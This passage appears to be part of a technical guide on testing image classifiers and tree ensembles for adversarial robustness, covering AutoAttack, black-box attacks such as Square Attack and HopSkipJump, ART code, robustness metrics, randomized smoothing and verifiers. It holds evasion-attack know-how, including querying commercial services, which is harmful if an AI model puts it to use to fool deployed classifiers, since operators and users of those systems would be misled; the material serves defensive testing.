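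After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best input it has found so far and continues from there. It therefore searches widely at first and then concentrates on the most promising area. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction, a technique called momentum.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of projected gradient descent on 43 models. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 models. On average, it reduced robust accuracy to 54.00%, slightly below the 54.84% under the strongest single version of the older attack. With Auto-PGD, a tester no longer has to search for a good step size for each model.

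Changing the loss made a bigger difference. Suppose a model gives three classes the logits 4, 1 and 0, which makes it about 94% sure of its answer. Multiplying all three by 10 leaves every decision the same, but the model's stated uncertainty drops to about one part in ten trillion. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round this to zero, and the cross-entropy gradient disappears with it. Croce and Hein's alternative, the *difference of logits ratio* (DLR), avoids the problem:

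DLR = −(Z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For the three classes, this is −(4 − 1)/(4 − 0) = −0.75 both before and after the multiplication. The formula needs at least three classes, so it doesn't work for a yes-or-no classifier. With DLR, average robust accuracy under Auto-PGD fell to 48.53%.

### AutoAttack combines four attacks

*AutoAttack* is Croce and Hein's fixed combination of four attacks:

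- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, untargeted.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine classes with the highest scores after the correct one.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that uses gradients, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after all four attacks. Each gradient-based run has 100 steps, so an image on which every attack fails goes through 1,900 gradient steps plus the queries.

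Four models from the 2020 evaluation show why the mixture helps. One came from Mądry and colleagues, and the others from Atzmon and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues, and Wang and Zhang. All the figures are percentages of CIFAR-10 test images that the model got right, at an L-infinity budget of about 8/255:

| Model | No attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
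|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.8 | 59.1 | 33.6 | 31.2 | 64.2 | 29.4 |

On Mądry's model, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same result. On Atzmon's model, the cross-entropy attack hardly works, while the other gradient-based attacks halve the model's accuracy. On Xiao's model, FAB has no effect, and the attack that doesn't use gradients works best. When an attack's gradients carry no useful information, more tuning is unlikely to help, but another method may succeed straight away.

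Attacks of similar strength can also fool a model on different images. Wang and Zhang's model classifies 31.2% of images correctly under the best single attack and 29.4% under the combination of attacks, so the other attacks must have succeeded on some images that the best one missed.

*Less is more* describes AutoAttack as the most used framework for evaluating robustness. By default, ART's `AutoAttack` class runs DeepFool where the original runs FAB, and testers can also supply their own list of attacks. A test report should therefore list the attacks that ran, and testers who want to compare a result with published AutoAttack figures should use the original combination. Since ART 1.19.0, according to NewReleases, testers can set how many parallel processes the class uses.

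### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them recent at the time. They used the same settings for every model instead of adapting the attacks to each defence. For 49 models whose predictions involved no randomness, they compared each result with the robust accuracy reported in the model's original paper.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8 of those. In the most extreme case, an MNIST model's robust accuracy fell from the reported 64.25% to 0%. The one exception was 0.03 points higher than the reported figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. AutoAttack also lowered the figures for all nine randomised set-ups in the study, after Croce and Hein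 modified the attacks to average over the randomness.

Some of the original papers tested only part of the dataset, so the choice of images may explain differences of a point or two, but it can't explain drops of 30 points. Most of the models that held up were trained with adversarial examples. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model, for instance, lost only 3 points. The study covers defences from around 2017 to 2020, so its failure rate shouldn't be applied to current models. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, since an attack designed for a particular defence may do better.

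### Newer gradient attacks in ART

Auto-PGD's steps mostly follow the current gradient. *Auto Conjugate Gradient*, which *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) introduced, gives earlier steps more influence. It calculates each new direction as

sₜ = gₜ + βₜ · sₜ₋₁

where gₜ is the current gradient, sₜ₋₁ is the previous direction and βₜ depends on how the gradient has changed. The input then moves according to the signs of sₜ. This makes the search cover more ground, and the wrong class closest to overtaking the correct one changes more often along the way.

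In *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Yamamura, Oe and colleagues (2024) found that the average size of β in this method was below 10 in several steps but reached about 500 in others. When β is that large, the current gradient has little effect and the attack repeats its previous direction. Their *Rescaling Auto Conjugate Gradient*, which ART now includes, checks for this, recalculates β with gradients scaled to length 1, and keeps the new value if it is smaller. In a 100-step run, its first check on whether to cut the step size also comes at step 43 instead of step 22.

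Yamamura and colleagues tested the new attack on 30 models built to resist attacks, and it beat both Auto-PGD and the earlier conjugate gradient attack on more than 90% of them. The gains were small. On ten models for ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, it reduced robust accuracy by 0.5 to 1.0 points more than Auto-PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss, and by 1.1 to 1.5 points more with DLR. The tests used the same 5,000 images for each model, so half a point means about 25 more errors. Auto-PGD was stronger on one CIFAR-10 model. The study compared single attacks, so it doesn't measure how much the new one would add to AutoAttack.

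A newer attack is worth adding to the set, but a tester should still run the others. Cinà and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks, allowing each one 2,000 passes through the model per image. All the top-ranked attacks varied their step size, but none found the smallest known change for every image. ART's Auto-PGD did poorly in some of these tests, partly because its default of five random starts used up the allowed passes. A tester with limited computing time should therefore choose the number of starts as deliberately as the budget.

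## How can a model be tested when only its outputs are visible?

A tester without access to a model's gradients can still send it inputs and study the outputs. This applies to companies that buy a classifier running behind a vendor's web service, and to anyone testing a decision-tree model, which has no useful gradients. Black-box attacks also help check white-box results. An attacker who knows the model's internals can do everything an outsider can, so if a black-box attack fools the model on clearly more images than a white-box attack did, something is wrong with the white-box attack.

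### Attacks that use scores

Many services return a score for each class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, use these scores to estimate the gradient by measurement. For input value i, the estimate is

gᵢ ≈ (f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

where f is a loss calculated from the scores, h is a small number and eᵢ changes value i alone. The linear model in the previous section shows how this works. Its score is s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1, and the input is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). With h = 0.01, raising a gives a score of 0.92 and lowering it gives 0.88. The difference divided by 0.02 is 2, which is the weight of a.

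Estimating the full gradient takes two queries for each value in the image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so one estimate takes 6,144 queries. For a 299-by-299 colour photograph, one estimate takes 536,406 queries.

ZOO updates only 128 values at each step, which takes 256 queries. It minimises almost the same quantity as the Carlini and Wagner attack, but replaces the logits, which services rarely return, with the logarithms of the class probabilities. For large photographs, it searches for a 32-by-32 pattern of changes and enlarges it to fit.

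On CIFAR-10, ZOO fooled the model on every image in the untargeted test, with an average L2 change of 0.200, compared with 0.180 for the white-box attack it is based on. On Inception-v3, a larger network for ImageNet photographs, it succeeded on 88.9% of images within 1,500 steps, or up to 384,000 queries per image. The experiments used h = 0.0001, with pixel values spanning a range of 1. The smallest step in an 8-bit image is about 0.0039 on that scale, so a tester can't send so small a change to a service that accepts only 8-bit files, and would have to use a larger h, which gives a rougher estimate.

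*Square Attack* doesn't estimate gradients at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, describe a random search, which works as follows for an L-infinity budget of ε:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each colour, set the change throughout the square to either +ε or −ε.
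3. Query the model. Keep the new square if it reduced the correct class's lead over the next-highest class, and discard it otherwise.
4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the model errs or the queries run out.

Each attempt uses one query. With the paper's ImageNet settings, the first squares on a 32-by-32 image would be 7 pixels wide, and they would shrink to single pixels after 2,000 of 10,000 queries. The square shape matters because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, process small blocks of neighbouring pixels together. When Andriushchenko's team changed the same number of pixels at random positions instead, the average number of queries on one network rose from 73 to 339.

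On three undefended ImageNet networks, with ε = 0.05 and a limit of 10,000 queries, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of images. Successful attacks averaged 197 queries on Inception-v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so the opening stripes were usually enough.

### Attacks that use only the final label

Some services return only the predicted class, which gives an attacker much less information. In the linear example, raising or lowering a by 0.01 leaves the label at class 1, so the estimated gradient is zero. Labels become informative only near the decision boundary. At (0.45, 0.45, 0.35), where the score is exactly zero, a slight increase in a gives class 1 and a slight decrease gives class 0. Even there, the labels show the direction of a's effect but not its strength. Label-only attacks therefore use queries to find the boundary, and then need many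 more to work out which way it slopes.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the *Boundary Attack*, which starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise. The attack takes a random step sideways, keeping its distance from the original image, and then a small step towards the original. If the model still gives a wrong answer, the attack keeps the new position; otherwise it tries another direction. It adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them still produce a wrong answer.

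This simple walk eventually found changes about as small as those from DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack. On ResNet-50 it needed an average of 1.2 million predictions to converge, although far fewer were enough for a barely visible change. Brendel's team also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one that identifies brands and one that identifies celebrities, using only the top name each returned. These models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly noticeable noise.

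*HopSkipJump* makes better use of each answer. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, also start from a misclassified input and then repeat three operations:

1. **Boundary search.** The attack repeatedly halves the interval between the misclassified input and the original until it has a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. **Direction estimate.** It sends many slightly altered copies of that point to the model, each moved in a random direction u. It then averages these directions, counting u positively if the model errs and negatively if it doesn't. The sideways parts mostly cancel out, leaving a direction that points across the boundary.
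3. **Step.** It moves in that direction, halving the step until the model errs at the new point. The next boundary search brings the input back towards the original.

The direction estimate uses 100 copies in the first round and 100·√t in round t, so it becomes more precise as the attack proceeds. The table gives the median L2 distance between the original and the altered image in untargeted attacks on ResNet networks:

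| Images | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| ImageNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

Even HopSkipJump needs many more queries than a good score-based attack. On ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 99.3% of ImageNet images within an L2 budget of 5, using a median of 170 queries. HopSkipJump needed between 1,000 and 5,000 queries to bring half of its adversarial images within the same distance of the originals. The two teams used different images, so the comparison is rough.

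Later attacks try to use fewer queries to search for the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares two directions at the same distance from the original. If the model errs in only one of them, that direction is better, and the attack doesn't need to locate the boundary exactly in either.

The script below runs ART's HopSkipJump attack against a service and counts the queries. `classify` is a placeholder for the tester's own call to the service and returns an array of class numbers.

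```python
import numpy as np
from art.attacks.evasion import HopSkipJump
from art.estimators.classification import BlackBoxClassifier

queries = 0

def predict(x):
    global queries
    queries += len(x)
    return np.eye(10, dtype=np.float32)[classify(x)]

target = BlackBoxClassifier(
    predict, input_shape=(3, 32, 32), nb_classes=10, clip_values=(0.0, 1.0)
)
right_before = target.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test

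attack = HopSkipJump(classifier=target, norm=np.inf, max_iter=20)
x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test)

fooled = target.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) != y_test
size = np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max(axis=(1, 2, 3))
robust = right_before & ~(fooled & (size <= 8 / 255))

print("Robust accuracy:  ", robust.mean())
print("Queries per image:", queries / len(x_test))
```

HopSkipJump is a minimum-norm attack, so the script counts it as successful only when the perturbation is within 8/255. Twenty rounds use about 6,200 queries per image for the direction estimates alone.

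### Decision trees and forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold and gives the same output for every input that reaches the same leaf. The output is constant between thresholds and jumps at them, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A forest averages many trees, which adds more jumps, but the gradient between them is still zero. ZOO's gradient estimate will also almost always be zero if h is tiny, because both queries will almost always reach the same leaves.

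ART's `DecisionTreeAttack` uses the decision tree's structure instead. According to Nicolae and colleagues, it follows an algorithm by Papernot and colleagues. The attack finds the leaf that the input reaches, then backs up one branching point at a time and searches the other branch for a leaf with a different class. It then moves each feature that blocks the route to that leaf just past its threshold.

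Suppose a tree first checks whether b is at most 0.35 and then whether a is above 0.5. It outputs class 1 if both hold and class 0 otherwise, so an input with a = 0.6 and b = 0.3 is in class 1. The attack backs up to the check on a, finds a class 0 leaf on the other side and lowers a to 0.499. Raising b to 0.351 would also have worked, with a change about half as large. The attack picks a leaf that is close in the tree but may not require the smallest change to the input, so a tester shouldn't treat its result as the minimum.

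This attack needs full access to a single scikit-learn tree. Label-only attacks are more useful against a forest, where changing one tree's answer may not change the overall result. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tried HopSkipJump on a random forest that classified handwritten digits after turning every pixel fully black or white. When the cutoff was 0.1 on a 0-to-1 brightness scale, about 96% of the adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. When it was 0.5, the attack needed 3,000 queries to bring the median distance down to 3, and 25,000 to bring 99% of the examples that close. The higher cutoff lowered clean accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 96% to 94.5%, but made the forest much harder to attack.

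### Attacks carried over from a substitute model

Adversarial examples for one model often fool another model trained for the same task. In a *transfer attack*, the attacker trains or downloads a substitute, runs a white-box attack on it and sends the results to the target. An attacker without suitable labelled data can query the target and use its predictions as labels. In ART, the tester wraps the substitute in an ordinary estimator, generates the examples with a gradient-based attack and passes them to the target's `predict` function, using one query per image.

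Early transfer attacks were unreliable. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built a substitute with the same architecture as their CIFAR-10 target, starting from 150 images, and attacked it with the Carlini and Wagner method. They set the confidence κ to 20 to make the errors more likely to carry over to the target. Only 25.3% of the untargeted examples and 5.3% of the targeted ones fooled the target, while ZOO's direct attacks succeeded 100% and 96.8% of the time, respectively.

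Transfer methods have improved a great deal since then. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 30 transfer and 29 query-based attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The strongest pair of transfer methods succeeded in an average of 78.5% of untargeted attacks. One of the two, SIA, applies many transformations to each image during the attack, and the other combines the outputs of several substitute models.

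How well adversarial examples transfer to the target depends on the substitute. Zheng's team tested every pairing of 12 networks from four families and found that examples transferred well within a family. Results between families were uneven, and similar designs didn't reliably predict success. Examples also transferred better between models trained in the same way, so a normally trained substitute may be a poor stand-in for an adversarially trained model. A tester should try several substitutes, including one trained as much like the target as possible.

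The best query-based attacks in the comparison, CISA among label-only attacks and MCG among score-based ones, also used a substitute model to guide their queries to the target. Square Attack was the best of the score-based attacks that rely on random search. If a real attacker could plausibly obtain a similar model, a test based on queries alone will probably underestimate the threat.

### Why a failed black-box attack is weak evidence

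A successful black-box attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but a failed one may only mean that the attack ran out of queries. In the Boundary Attack's ImageNet results, the median L2 distance fell from 31.95 after 5,000 queries to 2.71 after 20,000 on the same network. With an L2 budget of 5, the attack would therefore fail on more than half of the images at 5,000 queries and succeed on more than half at 20,000.

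Testers may want to limit the number of queries per image because large tests take a long time. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reported in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a test of 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would take almost four days, and the service might also charge for the requests. Zheng and colleagues found images on which every query-based attack either failed or needed a large number of queries, and attributed much of the difficulty to the images' distance from the decision boundary. White-box attacks could succeed on images where a black-box attack failed, because they had the exact gradient instead of an estimate.

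More queries won't rescue an unsuitable method. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST model with an L2 budget of 2, although its training had prepared it for L-infinity changes. Each black-box attack had 10,000 queries per image:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% |
| SimBA | 87.6% |
| Bandits | 80.1% |
| Projected gradient descent, 100 restarts (white-box) | 59.8% |
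| Square Attack | 16.7% |

A tester who ran only the first three attacks would have concluded that the model was highly robust. The white-box result was also badly wrong, as Square Attack showed.

A failed transfer attack doesn't show that a model would resist an attack aimed at it directly. Brendel and colleagues describe a defence against transfer attacks that trains a model on adversarial examples from a group of other models. It worked very well against the attacks in a 2017 competition.

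A test report should state the query limit and show how the attack's success rate changed as the limit rose. If the rate was still rising at the highest limit, the test stopped too early.

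## How are attack results turned into a measure of robustness?

Suppose a road-sign model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly. After an attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, it still gets 360 of those 900 right. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 36%. The *attack success rate* is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors, here 540 of 900, or 60%.

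An attack's success rate can mislead when a tester compares models. Suppose a second model classifies only 600 images correctly, and 300 of those remain correct under attack. Its robust accuracy is 30%, so it is worse than the first model both before and after the attack, even though the attack's success rate is lower, at 50%.

HEART calculates "robust" accuracy as a share of all inputs and "adversarial" accuracy as a share of the inputs the model classified correctly before the attack, so the same run gives 36% for the first and 40% for the second. Robust accuracy also counts images that the model misclassified before the attack but classified correctly afterwards. Ten such images would raise it from 36% to 37%.

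With 1,000 images, the 95% confidence interval for robust accuracy is about 33% to 39%. Comparing two models on the same images requires a different calculation, because only the images on which their results differ matter. If a repaired model gains b images out of n and loses c, its robust accuracy changes by (b − c)/n, with a margin of roughly 1.96 · √(b + c)/n. Gaining 50 and losing 30 is an improvement of 2 points, give or take 1.8. Gaining 160 and losing 140 is also a 2-point improvement, but the margin is 3.4, so it could easily be chance.

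Even a large sample can produce a different ranking of models than the full set of images. Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, ranked ImageNet models using 10,000 randomly chosen images and using all 50,000. Over 100 trials, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement.

### Combining several attacks

As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose attack A fools the model on 450 of the 900 images and attack B on 400. Separately, they give robust accuracies of 45% and 50%. If B succeeds only on images that A also fooled, the combined figure is 45%. If the two sets don't overlap at all, it is 5%. In the example they overlap on 310 images, which leaves 360 robust, or 36%. The tester can't work this out from the two percentages and has to keep a record for each image:

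```python
robust = classifier.predict(x_test).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
for attack in attacks:
    x_adv = attack.generate(x=x_test, y=y_test)
    size = np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max(axis=(1, 2, 3))
    wrong = classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) != y_test
    robust &= ~(wrong & (size <= 8 / 255 + 1e-6))

print("Robust accuracy:", robust.mean())
```

The added `1e-6` allows for rounding. Averaging the two attacks' results would have given 47.5%, which is too high, because an attacker can use whichever attack works on each image.

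The difference can be just as large when the attacks use different norms. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), which describes a separate testing framework, reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading CIFAR-10 models. A report that combines norms should say so and give the budget for each.

### Accuracy at every budget

A single robust accuracy describes one budget. A curve shows how accuracy falls as the budget grows:

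| L-infinity budget, in colour steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy of the road-sign model | 90% | 77% | 61% | 36% | 9% |

A tester can draw the whole curve from one run of a minimum-norm attack, using the size of the smallest successful change found for each image. Li and colleagues set this distance to zero for inputs the model already misclassifies. The median distance is the budget at which the curve crosses 50%, which is between 4 and 8 steps here. The mean distance is the area under the curve, but a tester can't calculate it if the attack fails on some images, because those images have no recorded distance. The median can still be calculated as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

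Curves for two models can cross, so which model looks better can depend on the budget. Li and colleagues found that AutoAttack ranked CIFAR-10 models slightly differently at L2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7.

### Empirical robustness and loss sensitivity

ART's `empirical_robustness` function reports an average distance. Nicolae and colleagues define it as

ER = (1/|I|) · Σ over i in I of ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ / ‖xᵢ‖

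where x′ᵢ is the attacked version of input xᵢ, and I is the set of inputs on which the attack changed the model's answer. The average therefore leaves out every input that withstood the attack.

Because empirical robustness averages only over successful attacks, it can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose an attack succeeds on 100 images, with a relative change of 0.02 on half of them and 0.08 on the other half. The empirical robustness is 0.05. A repair then makes the attack fail on the second half. The attack now succeeds half as often, but the empirical robustness drops to 0.02. If the attack never succeeds, the formula divides by zero. A tester should always report the number of successes alongside this measure.

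Dividing by the size of the input causes another distortion. The same change counts four times as much on a dark image with every pixel at 0.2 as on a bright one with every pixel at 0.8. The measure also makes sense only with an attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the model. A fixed-budget attack tends to use its whole budget, ε, so the result mostly reflects the value the tester chose.

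`loss_sensitivity` doesn't run an attack. It averages the length of the loss gradient at the original inputs:

LS = (1/n) · Σ ‖∇ₓL(xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

A low loss sensitivity means that the loss changes slowly around the inputs, but it doesn't show that the model is robust. The linear model from the section on gradients has weights (2, −3, 1) and a score of 0.9 at the example input. With the usual cross-entropy loss, its loss sensitivity there is about 1.08. Multiplying the weights and the constant by 10 leaves every decision and every distance to the boundary unchanged, but it makes the model far more confident, and the loss sensitivity falls to about 0.005.

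### Upper and lower bounds

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, and, as Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, points out, a security guarantee needs a lower bound. A *certificate* provides one. It is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated size alters the model's output. For the same inputs, norm and budget,

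certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

If a certification method proves 250 of the 1,000 road-sign images safe at 8/255 and the model still classifies 360 correctly under attack, the true robust accuracy on the 1,000 images is between 25% and 36%. The uncertainty comes from the 110 images that the attacks failed on but the certification method couldn't prove safe. A stronger attack might fool the model on some of them, and a better proof method might certify others.

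### CLEVER estimates a lower bound

CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced it as a measure that doesn't depend on any particular attack. It uses the model's margin, which is the predicted class's logit minus that of another class t. If the length of the margin's gradient never exceeds L within a distance R of the input, a change of size ‖δ‖ can reduce the margin by at most L · ‖δ‖. Class t therefore can't overtake while the change is smaller than

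γ = min( (Z꜀(x) − Zₜ(x)) / L, R )

For the linear model, L is √14 and γ is 0.9/√14 ≈ 0.24, which is exactly the L2 distance to the boundary. For an L-infinity budget, L is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 6, and γ is 0.9/6 = 0.15, which is exactly the L-infinity distance to the boundary.

In a deep network the gradient varies from place to place, and nobody knows its greatest length. CLEVER estimates it as follows:

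1. It picks random points within distance R of the input and measures the gradient at each.
2. It keeps the largest value from each batch of points.
3. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maximum values, to these batch maxima.
4. It uses the upper limit of the fitted distribution as L.

ART's `clever_t` does this for one target class, and `clever_u` takes the lowest result over all the other classes.

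Goodfellow objects that CLEVER only estimates a bound, which is not the same as establishing one. He describes a model that first rounds each input value up to the nearest of 255 levels per unit. This hardly affects its predictions, but it makes the output flat between levels, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. CLEVER's random points all miss the jumps, so it rates the model as extremely robust, although the network behind the rounding is as fragile as before. This is *gradient masking*, where gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples still exist nearby. Rounding inside the computer can accidentally have the same effect, and CLEVER gives no warning when it happens.

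In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied that CLEVER is a white-box tool. A tester who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating gradients, as ART does by default for filters. Weng and colleagues tested this correction on a 121-layer ImageNet network, using 100 images and the second-most-likely class as the target. The average score was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 after reducing the colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 after JPEG compression. Neither transformation raised the score, so the correction worked in these cases.

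The reply addresses only gradient masking that the tester knows about, so Goodfellow's point about unnoticed failures still holds. A low CLEVER score is a useful warning, but a high score needs to be backed up by attacks or a formal robustness certificate.

### The GREAT Score

The GREAT Score needs only the model's output scores, scaled to between 0 and 1, and a generative model that produces labelled test images. For each generated image, Li and colleagues calculate

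g = √(π/2) · max( score of the correct class − highest other score, 0 )

and average the results. If the two scores are 0.9 and 0.3, g is 1.253 × 0.6 ≈ 0.75. Each image takes one prediction, and on CIFAR-10 the calculation ran roughly 800 to 2,000 times faster than AutoAttack.

Li and colleagues present the result as a certified lower bound on the average smallest L2 change, but this bound doesn't hold for classifiers in general. The linear model gives its two classes probabilities of 0.711 and 0.289, so g is about 0.53, more than twice the true distance of 0.24. Averaging doesn't remove the problem. If a classifier's only feature lies between 0 and 1, no change can be larger than 1, yet the classifier scores nearly 1.25 if it is always right and very confident.

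The GREAT Score is better supported as a way of ranking models. For 17 CIFAR-10 models, its correlation with the ranking on RobustBench, a public benchmark based on AutoAttack, was 0.66. The correlation rose to 0.90 after Li and colleagues rescaled the models' output scores to match the results of Carlini and Wagner's attack on generated images. The rescaling also moved one model's GREAT Score from 0.124 to 1.116 without changing any of the model's decisions. GREAT Scores are therefore comparable only between models with the same kind of output layer and scaling, and they shouldn't be used as safe perturbation budgets.

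A tester can also use the measure to find groups of inputs that need closer testing. Li and colleagues scored six online gender classifiers, and all six did worse on generated faces with glasses. They checked one, DeepFace, with a 100-query Square Attack. Its robust accuracy was 65.8% for faces with glasses and 89.0% for those without.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces a robustness certificate, but for a modified version of the model called the smoothed classifier. IBM credits the version in ART to Cohen and colleagues (2019). The smoothed classifier makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, and outputs the class that the original model chooses most often. Let p be the probability that the original model assigns this class to a noisy copy.

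If an attacker moves the input by a distance r, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. When r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the winning class can't lose many votes. It loses them fastest if its region ends at a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. For the class to win a share p of the votes in that worst case, the boundary must be σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the input. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a bell curve lies. After the move, the class's share of the votes is

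Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ )

This stays above one half, and the class still wins, as long as r is less than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Suppose a smoothed classifier uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.25, and the base model predicts the same class under that noise with probability p of at least 0.9. The certified radius R is then at least 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32, where 1.28 is the standard normal quantile for 0.9. No change to the input with an L2 norm below R can alter the smoothed classifier's prediction.

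The tester has to estimate p by sampling, which adds a small risk of error. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the same class, p could be as low as about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 0.28. Even if all 1,000 copies get the same class, the certified radius is only about 0.62. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p but makes the copies harder to classify.

An L2 radius of 0.32 is small in L-infinity terms. Changing all 3,072 values of a 32-by-32 colour picture by about 1.5 colour steps each reaches that distance, while the usual L-infinity limit is 8 steps. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier but not the original network, so the team must deploy the smoothed classifier and run its extra predictions for each input.

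### Verifying networks and tree ensembles

A *verifier* tries to prove that an existing model gives the same answer everywhere within the budget. The linear model with the added unit shows how this works for a network:

s = 2a − 3b + c + 0.1 + 10 · max(0, b − 0.45)

The input (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) scores 0.6, and the L-infinity budget is 0.12. The simplest method takes the worst value of each term separately. The lowest a and c are 0.48 and 0.38, the highest b is 0.52, and the added term is at least zero. This gives a lower bound of −0.12 for s, which doesn't prove that the score stays positive. But the added term is 0.7 when b = 0.52, so these worst values can't occur together. The verifier can split the problem at b = 0.45, where the unit switches on. The lowest possible score in each half is 0.09, so the answer can't change within this budget.

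Large networks have many such units, and the number of cases can double with each split. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verifiers combine splitting with using graphics processors to calculate bounds quickly. Verifiers still time out on hard inputs, which leaves those inputs undecided.

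Decision trees are easier to verify because each leaf covers a box, with a fixed range for each feature. For a single tree, the verifier measures the distance from the input to every box with a different class and takes the shortest. In the two-question tree from the previous section, the attack found one such box 0.1 away but missed another 0.05 away.

In an ensemble, the verifier also has to check which leaves an input can reach at the same time. Suppose two trees each add a number to a score, and a positive total means class 1:

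| Tree | Condition | Adds | Otherwise adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a > 0.5 | +2 | −1 |
| Second | a ≤ 0.7 | +2 | −1 |

At a = 0.6, the total is 4. With a budget of 0.15, a can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.75, so either tree could output −1. Adding the two worst outputs gives −2. But a can't be both at most 0.5 and above 0.7, so the lowest total that can actually occur is 1 and the answer is safe.

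ART's tree verifier looks for *cliques*, sets of leaves whose boxes all overlap. To confirm that a set is a clique, it only has to check that every pair of boxes overlaps. Checking every combination of leaves across hundreds of trees would take too long, so the verifier merges small groups of trees and uses the merged groups to bound the trees' total output. Nicolae and colleagues list XGBoost, LightGBM and several scikit-learn ensembles among the models the verifier supports.

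According to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics*, the `verify` function returns an average robustness bound and a verification error at the chosen budget. Subtracting the error from 1 gives the certified accuracy. An input counted in the error may still be robust, because the method may have failed to prove it. Raising `max_clique` or `max_level` can tighten the result but takes longer.

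### Verifiers can have bugs too

A proof can be wrong if the program that produces it is faulty. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen inputs while resisting attacks elsewhere. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, none of which had been found by AutoAttack or by projected gradient descent with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. A correct verifier would never certify a region containing one of them.

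Three well-known verifiers issued false certificates for regions with planted errors. On one network, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each certified all nine such regions when using one of their two search strategies. Both relied on the same library, which handled average-pooling layers as if their windows never overlapped or left gaps, so their agreement was poor evidence that either was right. The library's developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou certified at least 90% of the regions with planted errors on three other networks, and its developers suspected a problem with an external solver. On most of the 26 networks, the tests found no false certificates.

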